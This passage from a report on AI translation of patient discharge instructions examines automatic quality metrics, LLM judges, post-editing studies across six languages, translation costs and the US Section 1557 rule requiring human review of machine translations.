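| take this drug with meals two times a day | None | 0 | 0.43 |

BLEU scores the two dangerous translations higher than the two harmless ones. The second and third rows each change one word, but "meals" is in the middle of the sentence, where a change breaks more of the longer word sequences than it does at "once", near the end. BLEU doesn't measure how either change affects the meaning. ROUGE gives the reversed instruction a perfect score because it contains all seven words of the reference, and this version of ROUGE has no penalty for extra words.

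Researchers normally calculate BLEU over a large collection of sentences, which makes a score of 0 unlikely. But the reversed instruction would still add more matches to the total than either correct translation.

The Colorado team also used NIST, which resembles BLEU but gives more weight to more informative word sequences. Lammert's article describes these as "more informative or clinically meaningful terms", but NIST counts rarer sequences as more informative, whether or not they matter clinically. The Spanish word for "not", *no*, is one of the most common in the language, so NIST gives it little weight even though omitting it can reverse the meaning of an instruction.

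Omissions are also hard to detect because leaving out a short passage barely lowers the BLEU score. Suppose a translation exactly matches a 243-word reference, the median length of the Seattle sheets, except that it omits a final 12-word warning about when to return. Only the length penalty applies, and BLEU falls from 1 to about 0.95. Real translations score much lower even before such an omission. When Anyaegbuna and colleagues compared four language models with professional translators, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.39, with a standard deviation of about 0.14. At that level, losing the warning would lower the score by about 0.02, far less than the ordinary variation between documents.

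### Scores that compare meaning

Newer scores try to avoid penalizing harmless differences in wording. One method turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital*, which used the method on medical texts translated from French into English, explains that texts with the same meaning should have similar embeddings even when they are in different languages. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows a and b:

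similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 when the arrows point in the same direction, and a negation can lower it only slightly. Suppose an embedding had just two numbers, one for the topic and one for whether the instruction is positive or negative. "Take with food" might be (10, 1) and "do not take with food" (10, −1). Their similarity is (100 − 1)/101, or about 0.98, because the topic number is much larger than the one that changes sign. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers without such clear labels, but two instructions about taking the same medicine with food still differ in little except what the patient should do.

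A high similarity score is also a poor sign of professional quality. In Anyaegbuna and colleagues' back-translation test, professional translations scored 0.92 to 0.94, while Claude Opus 4.5's translations averaged 0.987. Claude may have translated better than the professionals, but it is at least as likely that professionals rephrase more freely and that literal translations come back into English closer to the original.

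Other scores, such as COMET, come from neural networks trained on human ratings, as did the quality estimates in the 2023 physician experiment. *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026) tested which scores fell when a translation contained a particular kind of error. COMET and two newer scores, XCOMET and MetricX-24, detected missing subjects and objects. BLEU often scored the incomplete translations higher than the complete ones, as did GEMBA, a rating generated by a language model. GEMBA reliably detected wrong words, but COMET did not. No score in the study detected every kind of error, though a combination would have missed fewer.

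Learned scores such as COMET do catch some errors that matter. In *Benchmarking AI-Powered Translation of the EQ-5D-5L Patient-Reported Outcome Measure Using Automated Metrics*, Google translated "self-care" on a health questionnaire into French as something like "self-administered treatment", though it meant washing and dressing oneself. COMET gave this translation 0.398, compared with about 0.98 for translations identical to the reference. BLEU gave it 0, but it can also give 0 to a good translation worded differently from the reference.

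Negation remains difficult even for software built to find serious translation errors. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper on manuals for farm machinery, describes a 2021 competition to detect "critical errors", which change the meaning in ways that could affect health, safety, legal position or finances. For English to German, the best system's results had a correlation of only 0.55 with the correct answers, where 1 would be perfect. The paper also cites a test in which a strong quality estimation model failed to detect that negations had been removed or words replaced by their opposites. Simple rules do better on the narrower task of finding errors in numbers and units with few false alarms, so they could catch 5 mg becoming 50 mg, but they would not detect a missing "not".

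### Counting errors by type and severity

Human reviewers can use a more structured method called Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM. A reviewer marks each error and records its severity and its type, such as mistranslation, omission, terminology or grammar. Each severity level carries penalty points. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) gives the standard weights as 5 for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for punctuation. Some versions add a "critical" level, often worth 25.

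MQM would not confuse a reversed instruction with a good translation, because a competent reviewer would mark the reversal. The weakness is in the total. One common formula divides the penalty points by the number of words and subtracts the result from 1, giving a score out of 100. Here it is for three invented translations of a 250-word sheet:

| Errors in the translation | Penalty points | Score |
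|---|---|---|
| One wrong dose, marked major | 5 | 98.0 |
| Eight clumsy phrases, marked minor | 8 | 96.8 |
| One wrong dose, marked critical | 25 | 90.0 |

With only two severity levels, the sheet with the wrong dose scores higher than the sheet with clumsy phrases. Adding the critical level puts the two in the right order, but a 1,000-word sheet with the same dose error would still score 97.5. A hospital can prevent such a sheet from passing by failing any sheet with a critical error, whatever its total. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), which used a modified MQM on translations of the ancient physician Galen, found that critical errors were common in some passages even when the translation was otherwise adequate.

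Ray and colleagues used a 5-point margin when they found GPT-4o equivalent to human translators in Spanish. If they calculated their quality scores with this formula, that margin would be 12.5 penalty points on a 250-word sheet, enough for two extra major errors. The 1.6-point difference they found would be 4 penalty points, less than one major error.

This dilution may help explain a puzzling result from Colorado. Mundo told Lammert that MQM scores, like the automatic scores, were often high where clinicians found problems with accuracy and fluency. The clinicians also sorted errors by clinical risk, separating matters of style, ambiguous wording, and errors that could plausibly change what a patient does. MQM's usual severity levels may not capture this risk, since a linguist could reasonably treat "mild" in place of "severe" as a small error in one adjective. Briva-Iglesias sees a wider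 move from general fluency ratings towards error categories with clinical meaning.

Marking errors also takes judgement, and reviewers differ. Almaghout and colleagues compared separate rounds of MQM annotation of the same general texts, translated from English to German and from Chinese to English. Agreement was 0.51 on a scale where 1 means that two annotators marked overlapping errors throughout, and 0.36 for omissions alone. Agreement on the final scores was well below the level that researchers usually want before drawing even tentative conclusions. An MQM score from one reviewer therefore depends partly on who that reviewer is.

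### A rating scale tested on good translations

Rating scales like those used in Seattle are quicker than MQM because the reviewer scores a whole section or sheet. The Boston study of Claude Sonnet 3.5, by Carreras Tartak and colleagues, seems to have tested such a scale, since its title includes "Tool Validation and Reliability Study". The reviewers scored each translation for completeness, fluency, meaning, severity of errors and overall quality, and any score of 3 or lower required a written explanation and a further review.

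The paper reports no measure of agreement between individual reviewers. It gives separate averages for the two physicians and the two interpreters, and these never differed by more than 0.1. The averages could be that close because the two groups largely agreed, but they could also be that close if the groups objected to different translations.

A measure of agreement would not have helped much anyway, because almost every score was close to the maximum. Suppose two reviewers each approve 99 of 100 translations and each reject a different one. They agree on 98% of the translations, but not on which one is bad. Two people who each rejected one translation at random would also agree about 98% of the time, so a measure that corrects for chance would be about 0.

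To validate the scale, researchers would need to include translations with known dangerous errors and see whether reviewers gave them low scores. In Boston, the only low scores were for the disputed word for "concussion", which turned out to be acceptable. "Feasibility study", the paper's own term, describes it more fairly than its title does. Its results are much stronger evidence that Claude's Spanish is good than that the scale is reliable.

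### Language models as judges

A language model can also review translations. Unlike BLEU, it needs no reference translation and can give reasons for its judgment. The closest medical test, *Blinded Radiologist and LLM-Based Evaluation of LLM-Generated Japanese Translations* (Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues, 2026), used 150 English chest scan reports, each with two Japanese translations. One was a machine translation corrected by a radiology resident and a radiologist, and the other was unedited output from the language model DeepSeek-V3.2. Two radiologists and three language models compared the translations without being told which was which.

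The language models chose DeepSeek's version for overall quality in 83% to 95% of reports, while one radiologist chose it in 51% and the other in 21%. DeepSeek was one of the judges and may have favoured its own style, but GPT-5 and Mistral Large 3 also favoured its version. Agreement between the models and the radiologists was close to chance.

The two radiologists barely agreed with each other either. They said the translations were often nearly indistinguishable, so in many cases there may have been no right answer. Individual mistakes are better evidence that the models were poor judges. DeepSeek had translated "sequela fibrotic changes", meaning scarring left by an earlier illness, as something like "prognostic symptom". Two of the models praised the terminology, and GPT-5 did not mention the error. But such clear conflicts, where both radiologists preferred the corrected version's terminology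 and all three models preferred DeepSeek's, occurred in only 5 of the 150 reports.

Yamagishi and colleagues suspect that the models gave higher scores to smooth writing, partly because "natural" and "concise" kept appearing in their explanations. This is plausible, and it would mean that automatic judges have the same weakness as the readers who marked down clumsy wording and missed false meanings. The frequency of these words is weak evidence, though, because the models used them mostly when judging readability or style, where they are appropriate.

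Omissions are a problem for these judges too. In the general texts that Almaghout and colleagues studied, language models' agreement with human annotators on omissions ranged from 0.06 to 0.30, compared with 0.36 between humans. The models did much better on mistranslations, where one of the four matched the level of agreement between humans.

Performance also depends heavily on the model. In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) tested six models on German hospital documents, which were not translations. One task was to find clinically harmful errors in letters to cancer patients. The best combination of model and instructions caught 90% of them, while the worst, which used MedGemma despite its extra medical training, caught 13%. The most sensitive combination also had the lowest overall agreement with the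 experts, probably because it raised more false alarms. When the models compared two discharge summaries, swapping their order changed the models' choice in 17% to 34% of cases.

Using several models makes the verdict depend less on any one of them. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) used a panel of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language, and counted an error when at least two of the three reported one. The panel also had an English reference translation, which a hospital would not have for a newly written sheet. But the three models are newer than the judges in the medical tests, so those tests may understate what is now possible.

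### Comparing systems and approving sheets

BLEU, ROUGE and the standard form of COMET all need a reference translation. A hospital can use them to test software on old sheets that professionals have already translated, but not to check a new sheet that a patient is waiting for. For the new sheet, it could use only scores that work without a reference, such as quality estimation or a language model's rating.

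Automatic scores are more dependable for comparing translation systems than for judging single sentences, because scores that are too high or too low can average out over thousands of sentences. Almaghout and colleagues describe a 2025 competition in which scores based on language models were the best at ranking whole systems, but simpler similarity scores did better on individual passages. The best automatic methods for locating errors scored 9% to 13%, against 47% for humans. Translations are easiest to compare when they differ a lot in quality. In the study of Galen, automatic scores correlated significantly with the experts' judgement only for a text whose translations varied widely in quality.

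Comparisons between languages are much less reliable. Anyaegbuna and colleagues found BLEU scores ranging from 0.155 for Chinese to 0.543 for the highest-scoring language, although meaning-based scores were similar across languages. They attribute the low Chinese score to how Chinese characters correspond to English words. But BLEU compared one Chinese text with another, so a more likely cause is that written Chinese has no spaces, and software that splits text at spaces treats whole clauses as single words.

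Scores can also show when a system's output changes, for example after a software update. Slator's *Researchers Propose Roadmap for Integrating AI Translation in Healthcare* describes a plan in which automatic scores provide routine monitoring and a hospital's translators periodically review a sample with MQM. Mundo similarly recommends automatic scores for choosing a model, MQM for a closer assessment, and human oversight where mistakes would do the most harm.

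Like the Seattle averages, even a fair comparison can hide rare, dangerous errors. In the BLEU example, reversing the instruction lowered the score by 0.27 points. If a system reversed three instructions in 1,000 sentences, with the same drop for each, its average sentence score would fall by less than 0.001. A slightly smoother style in the other 997 sentences could easily offset that.

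## Professional translators editing AI translations in six languages

Someone who reads both languages has to approve each individual sheet, because automatic scores are not enough to do so. In post-editing, a professional translator corrects a machine translation instead of starting from the English. Post-editing is one way to meet the US requirement for human review. *Operationalizing machine-assisted translation in healthcare* (2025) recommends treating AI output as a first draft and leaving the final review to the translator.

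A careful edit of discharge instructions has four steps:

1. The translator reads each English sentence, then its translation, and looks for anything new, missing or changed.
2. They correct the errors and leave acceptable wording alone.
3. They go through the sheet again, checking medicine names, doses, times, negations and warning signs against the English.
4. They sign off the translation and take responsibility for it.

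The third step deliberately repeats part of the first, because a sentence can read well and be right except for one digit.

Brewster and colleagues published the main medical test of post-editing, *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies*, in October 2025. They call post-editing "human-in-the-loop," a phrase Briva-Iglesias finds dehumanizing. Briva-Iglesias adds that the speed and quality of edited translations would not surprise translation researchers, though medical researchers may not have known about them.

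### Six languages, three kinds of translation

The researchers took 20 free-text instructions that physicians at an American children's hospital had written for inpatients going home. The instructions averaged 75 words and required a 10th- to 12th-grade reading level. ChatGPT-4o translated each text using a single simple prompt. Translators at a commercial agency edited these drafts, while other translators at the same agency translated the English texts without seeing the drafts.

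The raters were 12 linguists (professional translators from a second agency), 16 clinicians and 14 family caregivers, with six to eight people per language. They saw each translation beside the English but did not know how the translation was made. All of them scored meaning, severity of errors and overall quality from 1 to 5, and the linguists also scored adequacy and fluency. As in Seattle, a higher severity score means a safer text.

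| Language | Raw draft against professional, all scales | Edited draft against professional, overall quality | Minutes to edit | Minutes to translate | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Generally lower | Similar | 3.5 | 18.0 | 81% |
| Armenian | Much lower | Higher | 11.2 | 13.0 | 14% |
| Bengali | Similar | Higher | 7.5 | 13.5 | 44% |
| Simplified Chinese | Generally lower | Similar | 7.4 | 18.8 | 61% |
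| Somali | Much lower | Similar | 3.9 | 21.0 | 81% |
| Spanish | Similar | Higher | 9.0 | 16.5 | 45% |

In Armenian, editing raised the overall quality of the raw ChatGPT drafts from 2.4 to 3.9, compared with 3.6 for the professional translations. In Bengali, the raw drafts (3.6) already matched the professional translations (3.5). Across the languages, raters preferred the edited version 46.5% of the time and the professional one 28.4%. Somali was the exception, with 38% for the edited version and 43% for the professional one. In Armenian, only 5% of the votes went to the raw drafts.

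The safety ratings were similar. ChatGPT's severity scores compared worst with the professionals' in Armenian and Somali, but its edited translations scored about as well as the professionals' or better in most languages. These averages could still hide a rare dangerous mistake.

Editing a Somali draft took less than half as long as editing a good Spanish draft, even though the Somali drafts were among the worst. The Somali editing may have been unusually efficient, or it may have left too much uncorrected. The second explanation seems more likely, because the linguists rated the edited Somali below the professional version for both adequacy and fluency.

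There may also be less timing data than the paper suggests. For individual languages, nearly all the published 95% confidence intervals extend about 17% either side of the average time. That is what would happen if the time for each text were strictly proportional to its length:

1.96 × 28.5 / (74.6 × √20) ≈ 0.17

Here 74.6 and 28.5 are the mean and standard deviation of the word counts, and 20 is the number of texts. Real translation times would be less regular, because some short texts are difficult. Perhaps the translators logged one total per language and someone divided it up among the texts by word count. In that case each language provides a single comparison, whose result could depend on who did the work. The average saving across the six languages would still be unlikely to be due to chance (P ≈ 0.01).

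### Linguists, clinicians and caregivers

The main results combine the three groups, and only 12 of the 42 raters were linguists. The averages for meaning, severity and overall quality therefore mostly reflect clinicians' and caregivers' ratings.

The linguists may have judged the Somali translations differently from the clinicians and caregivers. The linguists rated the edited version less adequate and less fluent than the professional one, but the two versions scored about the same on meaning (4.0 and 3.9), which all the groups rated. Clinicians and caregivers may have missed or forgiven faults that the linguists noticed. Fluency is a poor explanation for this, since the linguists rated the edited version lower on fluency too. The groups may also not have disagreed, because adequacy and meaning are separate scales.

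Other studies give mixed evidence on whether people without translation training rate translations more generously. For *Machine Translation of Public Health Materials From English to Chinese* (2015), Turner, Dew and colleagues had bilingual people with health backgrounds edit and rate Google translations. A public health student with no translation experience gave average scores of 3.9 for adequacy and 3.8 for fluency, while a certified medical interpreter gave 1.8 and 1.6. These two raters did not edit all the same documents, but a gap of about two points on both scales looks more like a difference in standards than like errors hidden by smooth wording. In the emergency department study by Carreras Tartak and colleagues, however, physicians scored Claude's Spanish very slightly lower than interpreters did for meaning and overall quality.

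If caregivers or clinicians rate raw AI text more highly than linguists do, fluency could be one of several reasons. The caregivers in the six-language study had lived in the United States for 20 years on average and the linguists for three, so phrasing influenced by English may have sounded more normal to the caregivers. Clinicians may care mainly about whether a parent would do the right thing, and overlook clumsy phrases that a translator would mark down. The groups were also very small, with only two linguists per language, so one linguist scoring a point lower than usual would lower their average by half a point. Raters of all kinds agreed only moderately in five languages (0.50 to 0.61, where 1 is perfect) and better in Armenian (0.77), perhaps because the raw Armenian drafts were so plainly worse.

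The test suggested earlier for physicians, with the same errors in smooth and awkward drafts, could isolate the effect of fluency here too. Some caregivers would have to read the translation without the English original, as most parents who need a translation do.

### What editors leave in

Editors start from a finished sentence, and if it reads well, they may keep the final version close to it. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in 24,220 passages that translators had edited for Amazon's English-to-Hindi service. The edited text differed from the original draft by about 43 edits per 100 words, and from another model's translation of the same English by 52. The researchers selected passages in which editors had changed the style or punctuation, so the effect may be stronger in ordinary work. But keeping a draft's wording is why editing saves time, and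 it is harmless when the wording is right.

Errors that remain after editing are better evidence of danger. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) planted 13 critical errors in machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts. Twenty-four professional translators edited the texts in Italian or Dutch. Six worked from plain text, and the others saw suspect words highlighted by one of three sources. The table gives the share of editors who changed the planted error.

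| Planted error | No highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong number | 67% | 83% |
| Two numbers swapped | 17% | 33–67% |
| "No significant differences" became "significant differences" | 50% | 33–50% |
| One enzyme's name replaced another's | 67% | 50–83% |
| All 13 errors | 44% | 60–63% |

Three of the six editors who worked without highlights failed to correct the sentence that had lost its "no", and highlights did not help with this error. Each percentage for a single error comes from only six people, so the totals are more reliable. In the experiment by Ki and colleagues, highlights did not help English speakers who could not read Spanish. Professional translators could make some use of them, although most said afterwards that the highlights had not helped them find errors.

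The editors also left ordinary mistakes in the text. In a sample of 148 passages, editing without highlights cut major errors from 55 to 19 in Italian and from 39 to 24 in Dutch. Faster editors improved the text at least as much as slower ones, so the short Somali editing times do not prove that those editors were careless.

Knowledge of the subject may matter as much as skill in translation. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, compared two groups editing French translations of research abstracts about language technology. The first group had four people with a background in translation or linguistics, including students. The second was made up of language technology researchers, whom the team had encouraged to edit translations of their own papers.

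| What happened to the machine's errors | Translation group | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 54% | 72% |
| Changed but still wrong | 9% | 8% |
| Left untouched | 37% | 19% |

Both groups also introduced some new errors. Minder and colleagues suggest that the translation group may have lacked the specialist knowledge to recognize some mistakes, or followed the usual advice to make only necessary changes. A hospital translator who has never heard of a nasogastric tube might accept "test tube". The translation group's final texts also tended to be worse when the draft was worse, a reason for caution in languages like Somali and Armenian.

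Neither study had a comparison group translating from scratch, so they can't show whether editors missed errors because the AI draft anchored them or through ordinary oversight. A translator working from the English phrase "no significant differences" is unlikely to write the opposite. But the Seattle study found that professionals working from the English also make serious errors, and an editor who misses some of the machine's mistakes may still produce a safer sheet than someone translating from scratch.

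### Does edited text beat a professional translation?

Ten years before the six-language study, Turner and colleagues got the opposite result. Two blinded raters compared edited Google translations of public health documents with professional Chinese translations, and chose the professional version for all 20 documents. The same team had earlier found the two methods about equal in Spanish. The Chinese drafts came from an older kind of software, and most of the editors were not professional translators. The researchers had also told the editors to correct only what was necessary and not to rewrite, and raters complained of word-by-word phrasing. The quality of post-edited translations evidently depends on the draft, the editor and the instructions.

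Brewster and colleagues used a newer model and professional editors, and they have good evidence that editing can repair a poor draft. Editing raised the Armenian score from 2.4 to 3.9, a large improvement, and the raters agreed well. The evidence that edited text is better than a professional translation is much weaker. The advantage in Armenian was only 0.3 points, and the professional translations set a standard that was not very high, averaging 3.6 in Armenian and 3.5 in Bengali.

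The paper does not report how many translators worked on each language. If one person edited all the drafts in a language and another translated all the English texts, the edited versions might have done better because the editor was the better translator. Having each translator edit half of the texts and translate the other half would prevent this.

The researchers also compared edited and professional translations on five scales in six languages without correcting for the number of tests, so chance alone could make one or two of the 30 comparisons look significant. When they call the two "similar", they mean that they found no significant difference, which does not rule out one large enough to matter. They also appear to have treated the 140 Arabic votes as independent when calculating the interval for the share that went to edited text (35% to 51%), although seven people cast them.

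These findings are based on ratings of 20 short texts from one hospital. No family took the translations home, so the study did not measure whether parents understood them, gave the right dose or came back when they should have.

### Time and money

Suppose a translator costs $60 an hour, or $1 a minute. The rate is invented, but the minutes come from the study. The Spanish draft is good, but the translator has to rewrite much of the Armenian one. The last column adds a separate three-minute check of medicines and warnings by a second translator.

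| Language | Translate from scratch | Edit the draft | Saving | Saving with a second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | $16.50 | $9.00 | $7.50 | $4.50 |
| Armenian | $13.00 | $11.20 | $1.80 | –$1.20 |

For 1,000 such texts, editing would save $7,500 in Spanish and $1,800 in Armenian. The second check would reduce the Spanish saving to $4,500, but in Armenian it would make editing cost more than translating from scratch without a check. An Armenian translator might reasonably prefer to ignore the AI draft, and *Operationalizing machine-assisted translation in healthcare* suggests letting translators choose for each project.

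Real savings may be smaller. Martikainen, Smolander and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Generative Artificial Intelligence Implementation Impacts in Social and Health Care*, timed four translators in a Finnish public health and social service as they edited GPT-4 drafts, mostly in Swedish. Editing was 14% faster than translating on average, but individual results ranged from 2% slower to 102% faster. The translator who gained least had produced 61% of the passages. At the 14% average gain, the Spanish text would take 14.4 minutes instead of 16.5, saving about $2.

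The two studies probably timed different things. The Finnish team estimated the time spent on each passage, excluding long pauses and later returns to it. The American translators recorded their own totals, and 17 minutes for 75 words suggests that these totals included research or revision as well as typing. Editors who did less research or revision would also have finished sooner.

Brewster and colleagues did not count the agency's preparation and waiting time, which must account for most of the several-day delay that Martos and colleagues describe. Cutting the work on a Spanish sheet from 16.5 minutes to 9 will therefore not get it to a family before discharge unless a translator is free to start at once.

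## The US rule on human review and what hospitals do in practice

An American hospital that translates discharge instructions with software must usually have a qualified translator review them. The requirement comes from regulations under Section 1557 of the 2010 Affordable Care Act. Section 1557 bans discrimination in health care on several grounds, including national origin, which can cover a patient's language. In practice, many families go home before a translator has started work.

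### When a translator must review the software's work

The review requirement is a single sentence, numbered 45 CFR 92.201(c)(3). According to eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, the government's online copy of the regulation, a qualified human translator must review a machine translation in any of three situations:

- The text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access.
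- Accuracy is essential.
- The source text contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

The rule covers only translations that meet at least one of the three conditions. Few clinical documents fall outside it, but Wu and colleagues describe it too broadly, as if it applied to every translation. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces the rule, was stricter in its commentary on an earlier version. Slator reported that HHS would not then accept software as the only tool for translating written documents unless a qualified translator checked the result and edited it as needed.

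The rule applies to organisations that receive federal money for health programs, such as hospitals, clinics, nursing homes and insurers. Youdelman and de Kervor (2025) say in *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557* that it covers virtually every organisation in the health system. It does not apply to patients or their families. A parent can photograph an English sheet with Google Translate and read the result without anyone reviewing it, so if a hospital withholds an unreviewed translation, the parent may just read a machine translation on their phone instead.

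eCFR's *Definitions* sets three conditions for a qualified translator. They must have demonstrated that they can write and understand both languages, be able to translate accurately and impartially using any necessary specialist vocabulary, and follow the profession's ethical principles, including confidentiality. The definition does not mention a degree or certificate, but HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a guidance letter, warns that an employee's own claim of fluency is not enough.

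"Qualified bilingual staff" is a separate category that covers only spoken help. A nurse in this category may explain the instructions aloud in Vietnamese, but must also meet the translator definition to review the written version. The same applies to physicians. In the emergency department pilot with Claude, a Spanish-speaking physician reviewed each translation within 24 hours. To do this routinely, a hospital would have to show that its physicians qualified as translators.

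The hospital would also have to justify reviewing a translation after it has been used. The 2024 letter, which is not legally binding, allows later review in emergencies, such as when an ambulance crew has no other way to talk to a patient, but an ordinary discharge on a Sunday evening would be hard to describe as one. Even in an emergency, a qualified translator must check the translation as soon as practicable.

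The regulation does not describe how to carry out a review, so a translator could skim the sheet for a minute or check every dose against the English, and either would count. How the review is done matters, because in one experiment professional editors who worked without highlighting changed only 44% of the critical errors planted in the text. The regulation separately requires language help to be accurate, so a hospital could meet the review requirement and still violate the accuracy requirement.

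### A medication change, a parking notice and an asthma leaflet

The table applies the three conditions to invented examples. Its results rest on a plain reading of the text, because neither the regulation nor the letter lists documents that pass or fail.

| Document | Critical to access | Accuracy essential | Complex or technical | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop lisinopril. Start losartan, 50 mg once a day." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Required |
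| "The north garage closes at 9 p.m." | No | No | No | Not required |
| Standard leaflet on controller and rescue inhalers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Required |

The parking notice is exempt because of its specific content, and other notices about parking could require human review. Instructions for low-income patients on claiming free parking could be critical to a benefit, and accuracy would be essential in a notice redirecting ambulances or emergency patients to another entrance. In its letter, HHS also advises hospitals to warn patients that an unreviewed translation may contain errors.

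The medication change and the asthma leaflet both need review, but reviewing the leaflet takes far less time per family. In the six-language study of post-editing, a translator took 9 minutes to edit a Spanish draft of about 75 words. At that speed, a 500-word asthma leaflet would take an hour, or six seconds per family if the hospital gave it to 600 families. A 75-word medication change would take 9 minutes for one family, who might be waiting in the corridor.

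Hospitals can therefore do much of the review in advance. In the Seattle sample, 27 of the 34 sheets consisted entirely of template text, which translators could have approved once for reuse. The share may be lower elsewhere, and the asthma leaflet would still need a new review whenever staff added a child's own doses.

### The rule after the policy changes of 2025 and 2026

In March 2025, President Trump issued an executive order making English the official language of the United States. It revoked a 2000 order on improving access to services for people with limited English and required the attorney general to withdraw guidance based on that earlier order, according to the Justice Department's notice in the Federal Register (2025). Family Voices, an organisation for families of children with special health needs, reported that in July the department directed federal agencies to consider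 offering services only in English where the law permits.

These changes did not release hospitals from their duties. The National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* explains that the order and the July guidance apply to federal agencies, not to organisations that receive federal money. The program campaigns for language access, but the regulation supports its interpretation. The sentence on human review was still in force and unchanged on 20 July 2026.

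In October 2025, a federal judge in Mississippi voided provisions of the 2024 rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) confirms that the rest of the rule remains in force, and HHS said in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the protections against discrimination by national origin.

In July 2026, HHS made a change that may matter more for enforcement when it removed the disparate-impact provisions from its Title VI regulations. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programs. The removed provisions also covered policies that harm one group more than others, even if nobody intended it. HHS will now pursue only intentional discrimination under Title VI. A hospital that gives everyone English instructions to save money disadvantages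 patients who can't read them, but it may not intend to discriminate.

LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people, notes that the July change applies only to Title VI. The review requirement falls under Section 1557 and does not depend on a hospital's intentions, so it appears to remain in force in late 2026. But its legal position may have weakened. The Mississippi judge ruled that HHS had read more into an older civil rights law than that law allowed, and an opponent of the language rules could try the same argument with Title VI.

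### Where the 8% figure comes from

The rule requires language help to be "accurate and timely", and hospitals struggle to provide both. One problem is the delay of several days that Martos and colleagues describe, and another is funding. Youdelman and de Kervor explain that hospitals generally have to treat language services as an operating cost because Medicare and most private insurers don't reimburse them. Eighteen states reimburse these services in the traditional fee-for-service part of Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes, and its counterpart for children.

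*Evaluating the quality and equity of patient hospital discharge instructions* (Austad, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined 200 records of adults who went home from one New England hospital between 2017 and 2022. All 100 patients who preferred English received discharge instructions in English. Of the 100 who preferred another language, 8 received instructions in it. Khoong cites this 8% figure, as do Wu and colleagues.

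With 100 records, the true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 15%. The sample also included 20 patients from each of five language groups, regardless of how common each language was at the hospital. Four Spanish speakers had instructions in their own language, as did two Haitian Creole speakers, one Cape Verdean Creole speaker, one Vietnamese speaker, and none of the speakers of other languages. If 60% of the hospital's non-English-speaking patients had spoken Spanish and 10% had belonged to each of the other groups, the same rates within each group would give an overall rate of 14%.

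Other hospitals do better. Austad and colleagues mention a children's hospital that started from 18% before an improvement project. For *Unveiling the gaps* (Jiang, Sats and colleagues, 2025), research assistants observed 175 discharges from two emergency departments in New York, including 73 of patients who preferred a language other than English. At least 45% of those patients' written instructions were in their preferred language, but the paper is inconsistent about whether its 55% figure refers to instructions that were in that language or instructions that were not. The 8% figure is therefore good evidence of a large gap at one hospital, but it is not a national rate, and it dates from before hospitals could use today's language models.

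Two physicians rated the original content of the New England instructions. The warnings about when to return scored 80.5% of the maximum for patients who preferred a language other than English, against 88.8% for English speakers. This was the only one of six areas with a significant difference, so it could be due to chance. If the difference is real, even a perfect translation would have given those patients a less thorough warning.

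### Comparing machine translation with an English sheet

A rough calculation can show how Khoong's preferred comparison, between machine translation and English-only instructions, works out in different languages.

Suppose 100 patients who speak the same language leave each of two hospitals. The first hands out only professional translations, and 8 patients get one in time. The second gives all 100 the software's version without review. The Seattle error rates for whole sheets lead to these results, where "faulty" means that a sheet has at least one clinically impactful error:

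| Language | Professional only: sound / faulty / none | Unreviewed software: sound / faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7 / 1 / 92 | 76 / 24 |
| Vietnamese | 5 / 3 / 92 | 18 / 82 |
| Simplified Chinese | 3 / 5 / 92 | 12 / 88 |
| Somali | 5 / 3 / 92 | 3 / 97 |

In Spanish, the unreviewed software provides 69 more sound sheets and 23 more faulty ones, a tradeoff many people would consider worthwhile. In Somali, it provides fewer sound sheets than the first hospital does, even though that hospital leaves 92 patients without a translation. The argument that any translation is better than none therefore depends on the language. The table's figures come from different hospitals and an older neural model, so newer software could change the results. The table also doesn't distinguish mild errors from severe ones.

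Those who oppose unreviewed translation have a good argument that isn't in the table. A patient who gets an English sheet they can't read knows they need help and may ask a relative, a pharmacist or the hospital, while one who gets a fluent but wrong sheet in their own language has no reason to ask. HHS also requires hospitals to attach a notice to discharge papers, in English and at least 15 other languages, saying that free language help is available. An English sheet with that notice and a spoken explanation from an interpreter is much better than nothing.

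Wu and colleagues add that even infrequent mistakes in abbreviations, diagnoses or medicines can put patients at significant risk. Austad and colleagues go further and say that studies show AI translation is not yet reliable enough for clinical care. But the one study they cite, from 2023, tested apps that interpret simple spoken communication, so it is weak evidence about the newer language models that matched professionals in Spanish.

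People who think strict review does more harm than good can point to the consequences of going without language help. Youdelman and de Kervor describe a count of 35 malpractice and negligence cases between 2005 and 2009 in which language barriers played a significant part. The 35 cases cost more than $5 million in damages, settlements and legal fees, and in 32 of them the provider had not used a competent interpreter. These cases show that poor communication can lead to serious legal claims, but the summary does not specify how many involved written instructions and does not mention translation software.

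The rule may also lead cautious hospitals to give patients instructions in English. A hospital that gives a patient an unreviewed machine translation of a medication change clearly breaks the rule. If it gives the patient English instructions instead, it breaks the rule only if it failed to take "reasonable steps" to provide meaningful access, which HHS judges case by case. A hospital lawyer could therefore prefer the English instructions even when the patient would be better off with the translation. The rule also treats all languages and software alike, so a Spanish translation from a system with a long record of accuracy needs the same review as a Somali one from a system that usually fails.

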